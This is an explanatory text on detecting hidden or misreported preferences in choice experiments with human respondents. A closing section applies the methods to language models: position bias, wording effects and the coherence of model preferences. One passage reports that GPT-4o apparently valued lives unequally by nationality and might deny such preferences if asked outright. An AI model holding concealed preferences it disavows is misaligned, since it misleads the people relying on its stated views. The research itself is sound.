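In both studies, the registered test found no significant reduction, and the encouraging result came from a different test or a subgroup chosen later. The evidence makes it plausible that a conjoint table helps some people answer honestly, but it is too weak to justify using two-thirds as a correction factor in another study. The studies also measure only how much bias the ordinary conjoint design removes compared with pairs that offer no cover, not how much bias remains in the ordinary design. And a respondent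 could sincerely care more about materials when nothing else distinguishes the shoes, in which case there was less exaggeration to remove.

The topics were also chosen for convenience. Horiuchi and colleagues considered testing attitudes to a candidate's race but expected to find too few suitable respondents. They thought many American conservatives would openly favour a white candidate, while many liberals care about diversity enough to vote for it. Their reasoning suggests that voters may conceal their racial preferences less than researchers suppose.

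### When respondents see through the design

In Dahl's experiments on political candidates, the design changed what respondents thought the research was about but had no detectable effect on their preferences. If knowing the purpose were enough to make people misreport, the most transparent design should have produced different preferences.

Perhaps few respondents had anything to hide, or perhaps those who did concealed it in every design. The sensitive row is still visible in a crowded table, and Horiuchi and colleagues cite evidence that people are good at finding the few rows they care about. A recruiter who worries about looking biased against parents may therefore notice "Children: two" wherever it appears. A story-like description of each applicant might conceal the attribute better than a table.

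### Choices without consequences

People can also misstate a preference when they have nothing to conceal. *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between the choices people make when nothing depends on them and those they make when they must live with the result. It can arise because respondents are careless, spend imaginary money too easily, or hope to influence what a company later offers. It is distinct from social desirability bias. An anonymous survey protects a recruiter's reputation, but the recruiter still faces no consequences for answering wrongly. A real hiring decision has consequences, though colleagues may be watching.

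Hypothetical bias affects some estimates more than others. *Discrimination Against Doctors* (Chan, 2023) cites a 2006 study by List and colleagues that found it in people's total willingness to pay but not in the values they placed on individual attributes. The random utility model offers a possible explanation. If people are more enthusiastic about every product because they aren't really paying, this adds the same amount to the utility of both options in a pair and cancels out. It does not cancel out when one option is to buy nothing. Bias also remains if people give imaginary prices less weight than real ones. Halving the weight on price would double the apparent willingness to pay for every other attribute, including a doctor's race.

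### Swiss naturalisation votes

The most direct comparison with real behaviour comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities decided immigrants' applications for citizenship by referendum, and voters received a leaflet that described each applicant. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports a survey in which a representative sample from the same population judged hypothetical applicants with the same kinds of attributes, and compares each attribute's effect in the survey with its effect in the actual votes. The survey design that showed two applicants side by side in a table came closest, with effects on average within 2 percentage points of the real ones.

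The voters cast secret ballots, so they had no need to please anyone. If survey respondents had been hiding a widespread dislike of certain immigrants, the survey should have underestimated it. The close match between the survey and the votes is good evidence that hypothetical choices can predict real ones for a decision as consequential as citizenship.

A close average match between conjoint estimates and actual votes is weaker evidence that the design uncovers concealed preferences than that it is accurate overall. An average over many attributes can hide a large error in one. If nine effects were each off by 1 point and the effect of a sensitive attribute was off by 11, the average error would still be 2 points. Even a close match on the sensitive attribute could mean either that the design uncovered a concealed preference or that respondents were willing to state it openly. To support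 the first explanation, a researcher would also have to ask people directly about the attribute and find that their answers disagreed with the votes.

### Patients choosing doctors

Chan studied 224 people who were shopping for a colonoscopy through an American website that lets patients without insurance compare doctors' prices. Each customer saw 14 menus of five hypothetical doctors, who varied in price, distance, gender and race, and picked one doctor or "None of the above" from each menu. Blurred photographs indicated race. Customers knew that the doctors were hypothetical and that their answers would determine which real doctors they were shown afterwards. They then received a menu of ten real doctors, made up of the eight that the model predicted they were most likely to choose and two random ones.

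Customers were willing to pay an average of $270 less for a Black doctor and $186 less for an Asian doctor than for a white one, against an average price of $2,122. The $270 is about what they would have paid to avoid travelling 100 to 250 miles. When customers booked a real doctor, they chose one of the model's top three predictions 82% of the time. Random picks from a menu of ten would be among the top three 30% of the time.

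These predictions support the model as a whole more than its estimate for race. Customers cared a great deal about price and distance, and a trip of more than 250 miles lowered their willingness to pay by $589. A model that ignored race might therefore have predicted the bookings nearly as well. Comparing the accuracy of the predictions with and without race would be a better test of that estimate.

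Chan's main experiment suggests that an extra attribute can also remove an excuse to discriminate. In it, 104 randomly selected customers saw a rating of one to five stars for each doctor's quality, which summarised training, experience and patient reviews. Among them, the penalty was only $26 for Black doctors and $24 for Asian doctors. The ratings may have corrected some customers' false belief that these doctors were worse. But a $270 penalty seems too large to come from beliefs about quality alone, because customers paid just $72 more for a five-star doctor than for a one-star doctor.

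Chan therefore thinks that part of the penalty was *deniable prejudice*, which people express only when they have an excuse. Without stars, a customer who prefers white doctors can imagine that the white doctor is better. With stars, the white doctor sometimes has fewer, which removes that excuse. So a filler attribute can remove a vaguer excuse that was available in every pair. Distraction seems unlikely to explain the smaller penalty, because the stars did not significantly change how much customers disliked travelling.

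The conjoint experiment in *Americans do not select their doctors based on race* reached a different result with a hypothetical forced choice. A national sample of 1,498 Americans each chose one doctor from each of 15 pairs, with names that suggested the doctors' race. Respondents picked white doctors 50.3% of the time, Asian doctors 50.4%, Black doctors 50.0% and Hispanic doctors 49.3%. None of these figures differed significantly from 50%. Reviews mattered far more. Doctors rated 5 on the review site Yelp won 63% of the time, compared with 38% for those rated 2.8.

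Every doctor in that experiment had a rating, so the best comparison is with the customers who saw stars. Even they valued the difference between a white and a Black doctor at $26, which is 36% of the $72 they placed on the difference between five stars and one. At the same ratio, white doctors in the national sample would have won about 9 percentage points more often than Black doctors, instead of 0.3. The 9 is rough because the rating scales differ, but the presence of ratings doesn't seem to explain the whole discrepancy.

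Several explanations remain. Respondents may overlook a name more easily than a face. Uninsured people paying for their own colonoscopy may differ from the general public. People with no appointment at stake may have chosen as they thought they should. The researchers behind the national survey interpret their result as a sign that American prejudice has limits, and they justify the method partly by citing Horiuchi and colleagues' published article on social desirability bias. Their conclusion is only as secure as that article's exploratory evidence, because respondents who successfully hid their prejudice would have produced the same 50%.

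### How much there is to recover

A design can't reveal much if people conceal little. Misreporting varied widely in the records that Bursztyn and colleagues collected, from most of the Ugandan tax evaders to a few per cent of all respondents in the Norwegian voting experiment. In Norway, moving the interview from the telephone to a screen removed a third of the false claims. Most conjoint experiments already take place on a screen with no interviewer, so the table of attributes can reduce only the misreporting that remains.

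Small amounts of concealment are very hard to detect. Suppose a researcher runs the four-group design on recruiters, with parenthood as the sensitive attribute and 200 recruiters in each group who judge ten pairs each. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for the share of pairs in which one group prefers the non-parent, and about 2.2 points for the comparison of all four groups. Concealment would have to shift the share by about 6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 2-point shift with the same probability would require nearly 8,000 recruiters in total, and more if their preferences differ widely.

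A shift of 2 points could come from a tenth of the recruiters each concealing a preference in a fifth of the pairs. If the researcher could identify that tenth, about 80 of them would be enough to detect the effect. This is why Horiuchi and colleagues put so much effort into finding the respondents most likely to misreport. But people who conceal a preference are hard to identify by asking. If only half of the selected recruiters were concealing one, the study would need more than 300.

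## Inferring a hidden preference from inconsistent choices

Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, look for hidden preferences in contradictions among a person's choices, without asking about them directly. They compare choices between options that differ only in the sensitive attribute with choices between options that also differ in other attributes. Adding these other differences is called *dilution*.

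### A cycle of four choices

Suppose a hiring manager chooses between applicants who are male or female and have either an MBA or a PhD. The manager picks the woman whenever the degrees are the same and the man whenever they differ:

| Choice | Picks | Rejects | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman with MBA | Man with MBA | Sex |
| 2 | Man with MBA | Woman with PhD | Sex and degree |
| 3 | Woman with PhD | Man with PhD | Sex |
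| 4 | Man with PhD | Woman with MBA | Sex and degree |

In each row, the manager rejects the applicant they pick in the next row, and the applicant rejected in row 4 is the one picked in row 1. Cunningham and de Quidt call this cycle a *figure 8*, after the shape it makes when drawn as arrows between the corners of a square.

No fixed set of additive weights can produce these choices. Choice 1 requires *v*(woman) to be greater than *v*(man). Choices 2 and 4 require

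$$v(\text{man}) + v(\text{MBA}) > v(\text{woman}) + v(\text{PhD})$$
$$v(\text{man}) + v(\text{PhD}) > v(\text{woman}) + v(\text{MBA})$$

If we add these two inequalities, the degree terms cancel and *v*(man) must be greater than *v*(woman), which contradicts choice 1. Allowing an interaction between sex and degree doesn't remove the contradiction, because even if each of the four applicants had a separate value, the cycle would require the woman with an MBA to be worth more than herself.

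A strong preference for one degree can't explain the cycle either, because a manager who puts MBAs first and favours women only to break ties would pick the woman in choice 4.

### What counts as an implicit preference

In Cunningham and de Quidt's model, the value of option *x* depends on the option *z* beside it:

$$u(x, z) = v(x) + \sum_i x_i\,\kappa_i\,\theta_i(x, z)$$

The explicit value *v*(*x*) is the same in every comparison. Each attribute has two levels, so *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 or −1, for example 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. An *implicit preference* is one whose influence grows with dilution. Its direction, κ<sub>i</sub>, is 1, 0 or −1, and its influence in this comparison is θ<sub>i</sub>.

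Suppose a manager's explicit value is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, but the manager also has an implicit preference for men. This preference lowers the woman's value and raises the man's by 0.5 when only sex differs, and by 2 when their degrees differ too. With equal degrees, the woman's total value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the man's is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the manager chooses the woman. With different degrees, the woman's total value is 1 − 2 = −1 and the man's is −1 + 2 = 1, so the manager chooses the man.

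Two assumptions make it possible to infer the direction of an implicit preference from choices. The first is that the preference's influence depends only on which attributes differ between the options, so it is the same in choices 2 and 4. The second is that adding differences never reduces this influence. For example, a preference about sex influences a choice between a woman with a Harvard PhD and a man with a Harvard MBA at least as much as a choice between the same woman and a man with a Harvard PhD. The second assumption does not determine whether the influence is greater when the man has a Harvard MBA or a Yale PhD, because neither set of differences contains the other.

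Cunningham and de Quidt prove a *representation theorem*, which specifies exactly which choices the model can produce. In a cycle, each applicant wins as often as they lose, so the explicit values cancel and only implicit preferences can explain the result. An implicit preference for men can't explain a cycle if every win for a man can be matched with a loss in a comparison where the preference had at least as much influence. To rule out a combination of implicit preferences, this matching has to work for all of them at once. A combination fits the data if no set of cycles rules it out.

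In the table, men lose when only sex differs and win when the degrees differ too, which fits an implicit preference for men. A preference about degrees cannot explain this pattern, because the MBA wins in choice 2 and the PhD wins in choice 4. A cycle of three choices is less informative. For example, the manager might choose a woman with an MBA over a woman with a PhD, the woman with the PhD over a man with a PhD, and the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA. The implicit preference could then be for men, for PhDs or for both.

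The theorem also implies that a cycle around the square, in which each pair differs in only one attribute, would count against the model, because no implicit preference can explain it.

The method misses many preferences. A manager who openly favours men, and favours them even more under dilution, will always pick the man and never produce a cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore recommend using options that people are nearly indifferent between.

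### Evaluating two options together

The method also works when people assign a number, such as a wage, to both options in a pair. If each attribute had a fixed value, a man with a PhD would get the same wage whoever he was paired with. Suppose instead that his wage rises when he is paired with a woman who has an MBA rather than a PhD, while the wage of a woman with a PhD falls when she is paired with a man who has an MBA rather than a PhD. A view about degrees would move both wages in the same direction, so the opposite movements indicate an implicit preference for men.

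*Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes a judge who gives equal sentences to a black and a white defendant sentenced together, but gives long sentences to a pair of black defendants and short sentences to a pair of white defendants. Inferring an implicit preference for white defendants from these choices requires assuming that race has more influence when both defendants are of the same race. This assumption is plausible because many other things the two have in common could explain a pair of long sentences.

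### Rules, reputation and unconscious associations

Three psychological explanations fit the model. In one, the manager prefers men but follows a rule for otherwise equal cases, and is not necessarily hiding anything. Job advertisements at the Norwegian School of Economics, for example, routinely state that women will be preferred if qualifications are equivalent. Such a rule determines choices 1 and 3 but leaves the manager free to act on the preference for men in choices 2 and 4.

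Another manager may want to look fair, to other people or to themselves. If the candidates' degrees differ, an observer can attribute part of the choice to the degrees. In Cunningham and de Quidt's model of evaluations, if the observer is equally uncertain about the manager's views on sex and on degrees, this makes the incentive to disguise a preference about sex half as strong as when only sex differs. But a second difference can also make the preference more obvious. Picking a man with a PhD over a woman with a Nobel Prize reveals more than picking him over a woman with a PhD.

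The preference may also be unconscious. A manager might have a good feeling about the man but believe that sex should not count. If the candidates differ only in sex, the feeling must come from that difference, and the manager can discount it. If their degrees also differ, the feeling might reflect a sound judgement about degrees, so the manager discounts only part of it. Caruso and colleagues suggested something similar about the students who did not notice their preference for thin teammates. Under this explanation, influence is guaranteed to grow with dilution only in special cases, such as when the options have just two attributes.

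### Selfishness and risk

Christine Exley's 2016 study examined whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. Participants chose between sure payments and lotteries, which went either to themselves or to a charity (or another participant). Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed the choices of 86 participants at seven chances of winning, giving 602 sets of choices. They counted a set as implicitly selfish if the participant preferred a sure sum for charity to a smaller sure sum for themselves, but took their own payment whenever one payment was sure and the other was a lottery. The remaining choices also had to complete the cycles of inconsistent choices.

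| Implicit preference | Sets with such a cycle | If people chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| For oneself | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| For safety | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| For risk | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Forty-four participants (51%) had at least one selfish cycle, but a person choosing at random would have about a 45% chance of at least one in seven sets. Repeated cycles are better evidence. Thirty-three participants had two or more, compared with about nine if everyone had chosen at random.

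The selfish cycles also depend on a choice that participants never made directly. Cunningham and de Quidt inferred the preference between two sure payments from an earlier question about $10 for the participant and a larger sum for charity, assuming that the same exchange rate applied to smaller sums. They could not detect the opposite cycle, an implicit preference for generosity, from these data, so the two cannot be compared.

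For risk, 30% of participants had cycles only in the direction of safety and 15% only in the direction of risk. Cycles towards safety were not clearly more common than random choice would produce (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 14.4%). But they were about twice as common as cycles towards risk (*p* = 0.009), which purely random choice would not explain.

### Cycles by mistake

Even ordinary mistakes can produce more cycles in one direction than the other. Consider a manager who puts MBAs first and favours women as a tie-breaker. This manager's true preferences agree with choices 1, 2 and 3 in the first table, so one mistake in choice 4 completes the cycle. At the swap rate of 14.6% used earlier to illustrate Clayton and colleagues' correction, the probability is

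$$0.146 \times 0.854^3 \approx 0.09$$

The reverse cycle, which would indicate a hidden preference for women, requires three mistakes and has a probability of about 0.003. A researcher who studied many such managers would find over 30 times as many cycles indicating a hidden preference for men, although none of the managers had one. The imbalance would be smaller if people made fewer mistakes when the applicants are very unequal, as they are in choice 4.

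Repeating all four choices on another day is a good check. If the mistakes are independent, this manager would have only about a 0.8% chance of completing the same cycle both times. The researcher should mix the choices with unrelated tasks so that the manager doesn't just repeat remembered answers.

### Welfare applicants

Cunningham and de Quidt also reanalysed a 2013 experiment by Christopher DeSante, in which Americans divided up to $1,500 of welfare money between two hypothetical applicants, with any unspent money going to reduce the government deficit. The applicants' names suggested their race, and each participant saw either two applicants of the same race or one black and one white applicant.

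If participants implicitly prefer white applicants, the gap between the races should be more favourable to white applicants in same-race pairs than in mixed-race pairs. This again assumes that race has more influence when both applicants are of the same race. The gap shifted in that direction, by $71 (*p* = 0.02) among participants who had no information about the applicants' work ethic and by $66 (*p* = 0.08) among those who had some.

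Part of the $71 may have a simpler explanation. Cunningham and de Quidt estimate that in mixed pairs the black applicant received about $595 and the white applicant $551. If participants settled on a total and then split it, openly giving the black applicant slightly more, they would split it evenly in same-race pairs, and the $44 gap would disappear without any implicit preference. Only the remaining $27, the amount by which white applicants did better in same-race pairs, would need another explanation.

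This alternative does not work for participants who knew about work ethic, because white applicants already received about $13 more in their mixed pairs. But the evidence from that group is weaker, and in both groups the names may have suggested social class as well as race.

### A choice between films

The idea of using a second difference as cover is much older than this model. In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), Snyder, Kleck and colleagues let people choose whether to watch a film beside a disabled person or someone without a disability. Sometimes both places offered the same film, which made it hard to give another reason for avoiding the disabled person. People avoided the disabled person more when the films differed and they could claim to prefer the other one.

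The 2003 article *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes* cites the study as evidence that people physically avoid contact with disabled people. It is less certain that they also concealed a preference. Cunningham and de Quidt point out that the results could come from people whose preferences differ but who each choose consistently.

Suppose 40% of people always avoid the disabled person, while the other 60% like the disabled person's company but care more about the film. With identical films, 60% sit beside the disabled person. With different films, if the second group's tastes are evenly split, only half of that group does so, and the share falls to 30%. The recruiters in the earlier two-attribute example followed the same pattern.

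If each person makes only one choice, a cycle in the majority's choices doesn't by itself show that anyone is inconsistent. A consistent person can agree with at most three of the four choices in a cycle, so someone must be inconsistent only if agreement averages more than 75% across the four. In the film example, it averages 65%.

### Was the undiluted choice dishonest?

If a manager repeats the same cycle of choices so reliably that mistakes are an unlikely explanation, the manager may prefer men but pick women to look fair when the candidates differ only in sex. Alternatively, both kinds of choice may be sincere, and the manager may weigh sex differently when the degrees also differ. Which explanation is correct matters little to applicants, who nearly always differ in several ways, but it matters to anyone who wants to accuse the manager of lying.

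An effect that merely weakens when the options differ in more ways is poor evidence of dishonesty, because respondents have less attention to give each difference. In Horiuchi and colleagues' study of shoes, the effect weakened even among respondents who supposedly had nothing to hide.

A reversal is harder to explain by distraction, because inattention can reduce a weight to zero but would not normally change its sign. Cunningham and de Quidt add that in most theories of shifting weights, the weight on sex depends only on which sexes are available. All four pairs contain one man and one woman, so these theories can't explain the figure 8. It could arise if a manager sincerely preferred women but valued a degree more when a man held it, though Cunningham and de Quidt consider this far-fetched.

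A reversal may still be sincere. A manager might believe in favouring women as a tie-breaker, or an unconscious association might influence the manager only when the degrees differ.

Several experiments could help to separate dishonesty from a sincere change in weights:

- **Change the audience.** Some managers could expect to discuss their choices with a colleague, while others choose anonymously and get the applicant they pick. If managers favour women in undiluted pairs only when they expect a discussion, they were probably trying to look fair. If they do so anonymously too, the choice is more likely to be sincere, although some people also want to look fair in their own eyes.
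- **Add information without an excuse.** The researcher could lengthen the table with rows that are identical for both applicants. Managers then have more to read but no new reason to pick the man. If they switch to him anyway, the cause is more likely to be the complexity of the task than the cover provided by another difference.
- **Make the whole pattern visible.** Cunningham and de Quidt suggest that earlier choices constrain people who are protecting a reputation, but not people with an unconscious preference. The researcher could tell some managers in advance that an observer will see all their choices together. Those protecting a reputation should then switch less often. The researcher should not show managers the list itself, because they might discover an unconscious preference and correct it.

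## Running choice experiments on language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token according to those probabilities. A researcher can describe two job applicants to a model, tell it to reply with A or B, and treat the reply as a choice. Most of the hiring study's design carries over, but some of its problems disappear and others get worse.

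### What changes when the respondent is a model

A model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so nothing carries over between choice tasks if each has its own conversation. The researcher can also show the model an applicant with two children and then, in a new conversation, show it the same applicant without children against the same opponent. This is impossible with a recruiter, who cannot start afresh. The AMCE is defined by comparing these two responses. Randomisation is then needed only to sample from the many possible pairs.

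Sometimes the researcher doesn't need repeated choices at all. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities is the logit model. If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the tokens "A" and "B", then

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

where τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. With recruiters, the left-hand side has to come from many choices. With a model whose scores are public, one query gives it exactly. Many companies hide the scores, and then the researcher has to sample. If the true share is 60%, a hundred answers estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Sampling is also necessary for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning differs from run to run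 and the choice depends on it.

Direct access to the scores doesn't make weights comparable between models. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment on investments, an extra percentage point of expected return raised the log odds of a choice by 1.48 in Google's Gemma 4 and by 0.04 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, other things equal. As with the two groups of recruiters, this difference doesn't show that Gemma's preference for higher returns was nearly 40 times as strong as Llama's.

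Samples are also cheap. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, spent about $800 testing 20 models in several experiments. But collecting more answers from one model doesn't show what other models prefer. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models and caution that their pooled results describe only those five.

The same applies to wordings. Suppose a model's preference for non-parents varies between reasonable wordings of the question with a standard deviation of 5 points. A study with one wording has an error of about 5 points no matter how often the researcher repeats the question, while using ten wordings reduces the error to about 1.6 points. Counting one version of a model, with its settings and instructions, as one respondent seems safest.

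### The model's own choices and its imitations

The instructions determine whose preferences the experiment measures. If researchers only ask the model which option it prefers, its choices reflect its own default tendencies. If they tell it "You are a recruiter at a small firm", its choices reflect how it imitates such a recruiter.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models for their own preferences and also told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician. The preferences it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. These figures describe the model's picture of the politicians, and checking its accuracy would require the politicians' own choices.

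In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a case in between, in which models booked hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. These choices show what a model does for someone by default. Adding a short description of the user changed the choices drastically. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel's club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night. Business travellers in a study of real guests by Masiero and colleagues valued it at HK$513. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheapest room every time.

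The HK$92,562 figure is so large partly because it comes from dividing by the weight on price, which is close to zero when someone else pays. Even so, both results look like exaggerated versions of how people choose. Real students, for example, sometimes pay a little more for a booking they can cancel. Before replacing human respondents with imitations, researchers should compare the imitations' choices with those of similar real people on the same attributes.

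### A procedure

To measure a model's own dispositions in the hiring study, the researcher writes the profiles, giving each attribute a description of similar length, and fixes the instruction and the permitted answers. Each pair goes into a new conversation twice, with the applicants in opposite positions. If the model's scores are hidden, the researcher repeats each order, perhaps ten times. The next step is to fit a logit model with a position term:

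$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha + \sum_k w_k\,(x_{Ak} - x_{Bk})$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight on attribute *k*, and α is the advantage of being listed first. When the options are whole statements or tasks instead of bundles of attributes, the researcher replaces the sum with the difference between the two options' scores. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which derives scores from pairwise wins and losses. Researchers often convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

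Suppose a model picks the first applicant 80% of the time when that applicant is the non-parent and 70% of the time when that applicant is the parent. The log odds of picking the first applicant are 1.39 and 0.85. Half their sum, 1.12, is the position bias α. Half their difference, 0.27, is the preference for the non-parent, who would win 57% of the time if position had no effect. Averaging the non-parent's win rates in the two orders (80% and 30%) gives 55%, because position bias shrinks the measured preference and averaging doesn't correct for that. Buchanan and Foster therefore use the half-difference.

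The researcher then tests whether the fitted model predicts choices that were left out of the fit. The researcher should hold out whole pairs, because predicting the eleventh answer to a pair from the first ten is too easy. Finally, the researcher rewords the instruction, changes the labels, repeats the whole procedure and reports how much the estimates change.

Researchers can also train a chosen preference into a model and test whether the whole procedure recovers it, which would be impossible with recruiters. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk and report that its later choices matched the targets closely.

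### Position bias

Position can matter more to a model than the preference under study. Wang and colleagues estimated α for 20 models in two experiments, one with questions to answer and one with work tasks. Converted from their Elo figures, the chance of picking the first of two equally attractive options was:

| Model | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 94% | 99.6% |
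| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 20% | 98% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18% | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 16% | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 41% | 52% |

Two of these models strongly favoured the question listed second but the work task listed first, so a correction from one experiment can't be used in another. The bias was smaller in models that reasoned before answering, averaging about 100 Elo points in both experiments, compared with 230 and 417 for models that didn't reason.

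A large position bias can hide a real preference even if the researcher swaps the order of the options. Suppose one work task would beat another 86% of the time if position had no effect. With Llama 3.3 70B's position bias, that task would win 99.9% of the time when listed first and 2% when listed second, or 51% overall. Including a position term in the analysis can recover the 86%, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the few trials in which Llama picks the second option, and it is right only if position adds the same amount to every option.

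Using Reusens and colleagues' estimates, the effect of list position can be expressed in money. For Llama 3.3 70B, being listed first was worth HK$660 to HK$960 a night, when rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was worth HK$100 to HK$150. They also tested four smaller models but excluded them because these models tended to pick the first room regardless of its attributes, and some seemed to prefer higher prices. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the published results describe only models whose choices fit the method.

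Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias more charitably, concluding that models express indifference by always picking "A". When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also show that averaging over both orders improves predictions of held-out choices. But a fixed bonus for the first option would have the same effects. It would decide the choice whenever two options differ in value by less than the bonus, so a large bonus would make many real preferences look like indifference. Averaging would improve the predictions in this case too.

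Buchanan and Foster tested the effect of position directly by offering the same investment as both A and B. In nine of their 12 models, the favoured label received more than 95% of the probability on average. This is a problem in a study of bias, where a researcher may use applicants who are identical except for the sensitive attribute. Buchanan and Foster consider it harmless in their case because the model gets the same investment either way.

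### Wording

The hotel study also shows how much a description can matter. Reusens and colleagues used seven attributes, which make 480 possible rooms, and paired each room once to get 240 choices. These are three of the resulting values, in HK$ per night:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Real guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
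| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

Swapping the rooms within each pair changed the value of the view from 511 to 193 for Llama and from 116 to 365 for GPT-4o, so single figures are unreliable. The club's high value was more consistent. But the prompt described the club at length, including its breakfast and evening cocktails, and described the view in only a few words. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description of the club, the club's value fell by about half for all three models. When they added boats and sunsets to the description of the view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

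They warn that hotels could exploit this. However, the changes altered content as well as length, and a guest who learns that breakfast is included should be willing to pay more. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to use extra words that add no new information.

Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability when they kept the meaning the same. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the instruction and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The resulting values correlated highly across versions in both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The correlation over many options can be high even if the value of one option changes a lot, so researchers studying a single sensitive attribute need to check that attribute separately.

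The study design can also create an apparent wording effect. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study of job applications, the Black and white names appeared on different applications, and Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants on a five-point scale after a rewording. Comparing the same applications across wordings reduced the effect to 0.01. Every wording should therefore use the same set of profiles, with each name or level appearing equally often on each profile.

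### How coherent are the choices?

If a model's choices contradict each other, no set of scores can summarise them. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and used an algorithm to concentrate on pairs whose values seemed close. They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which is related to the probit model and gives each outcome its own average value and amount of noise.

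Larger models had more coherent preferences. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips. The fitted values also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call these stated preferences, in the economists' sense.

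They also calculated exchange rates between goods. For a good *X*, they fitted

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

to the values of different quantities *N*, dropping goods that fitted the curve badly, and worked out what quantities of two goods had equal value. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, even though, they say, it may deny such preferences if asked outright. This figure sounds more extreme than the choices behind it may be. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 1. A rate of ten to one then corresponds to a difference in value of 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46, and the model would choose to save one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time. Researchers should report the choice probabilities alongside an exchange rate.

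Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged the claim of coherence using outcomes from the same study. They varied the intensity of a property and left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity. In an invented example, a government might ban a religion at the lowest of seven steps, tolerate it in the middle and protect it by law at the top. They built 100 such ladders and compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that favours the property should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one, whichever unrelated statement it is compared with.

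On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never decreased. Yet when the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the higher step 97.3% of the time, so their choices were inconsistent. For example, a model might prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but prefer B to the improved A.

The test behind the 59.5% can be too strict. One different answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, and 77% of the curves showed a statistically significant trend. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the property and always gives the same answer produces a flat curve, which passes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, and it had the fewest curves with a significant trend.

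Both sets of results can be true. Three random outcomes out of 500 usually differ a lot in value, so cycles among them should be rare, while neighbouring levels of a single attribute are close in value. A model can have a reliable overall ranking and still be unreliable about small differences. A researcher making claims about small differences has to test several levels of the attribute instead of assuming that the model always chooses more of a good thing.

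Reasoning helped some models. It raised the share of curves without a dip from 41.3% to 58.6% in GPT-5.4 and from 25.3% to 58.2% in the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. But it lowered the share from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5. Results with reasoning off therefore may not apply to the same model with reasoning on.

Buchanan and Foster tested coherence in a narrower setting, where models chose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning. When one investment had both a higher return and lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability, and cyclic preferences were rare in most models. All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. For example, the estimates imply that Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B would choose an investment with an expected return of 15% and a standard deviation of 40% over one with 10% and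 30%, while Mistral's Ministral 3 would choose the safer one.

The models did worst on label symmetry, described above, and on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested the second by adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds between the first two by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best model, the factor was about 1.2. Weights estimated from pairs are therefore a poor guide to how a model would choose from a longer list.

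### Tasks the model has to perform

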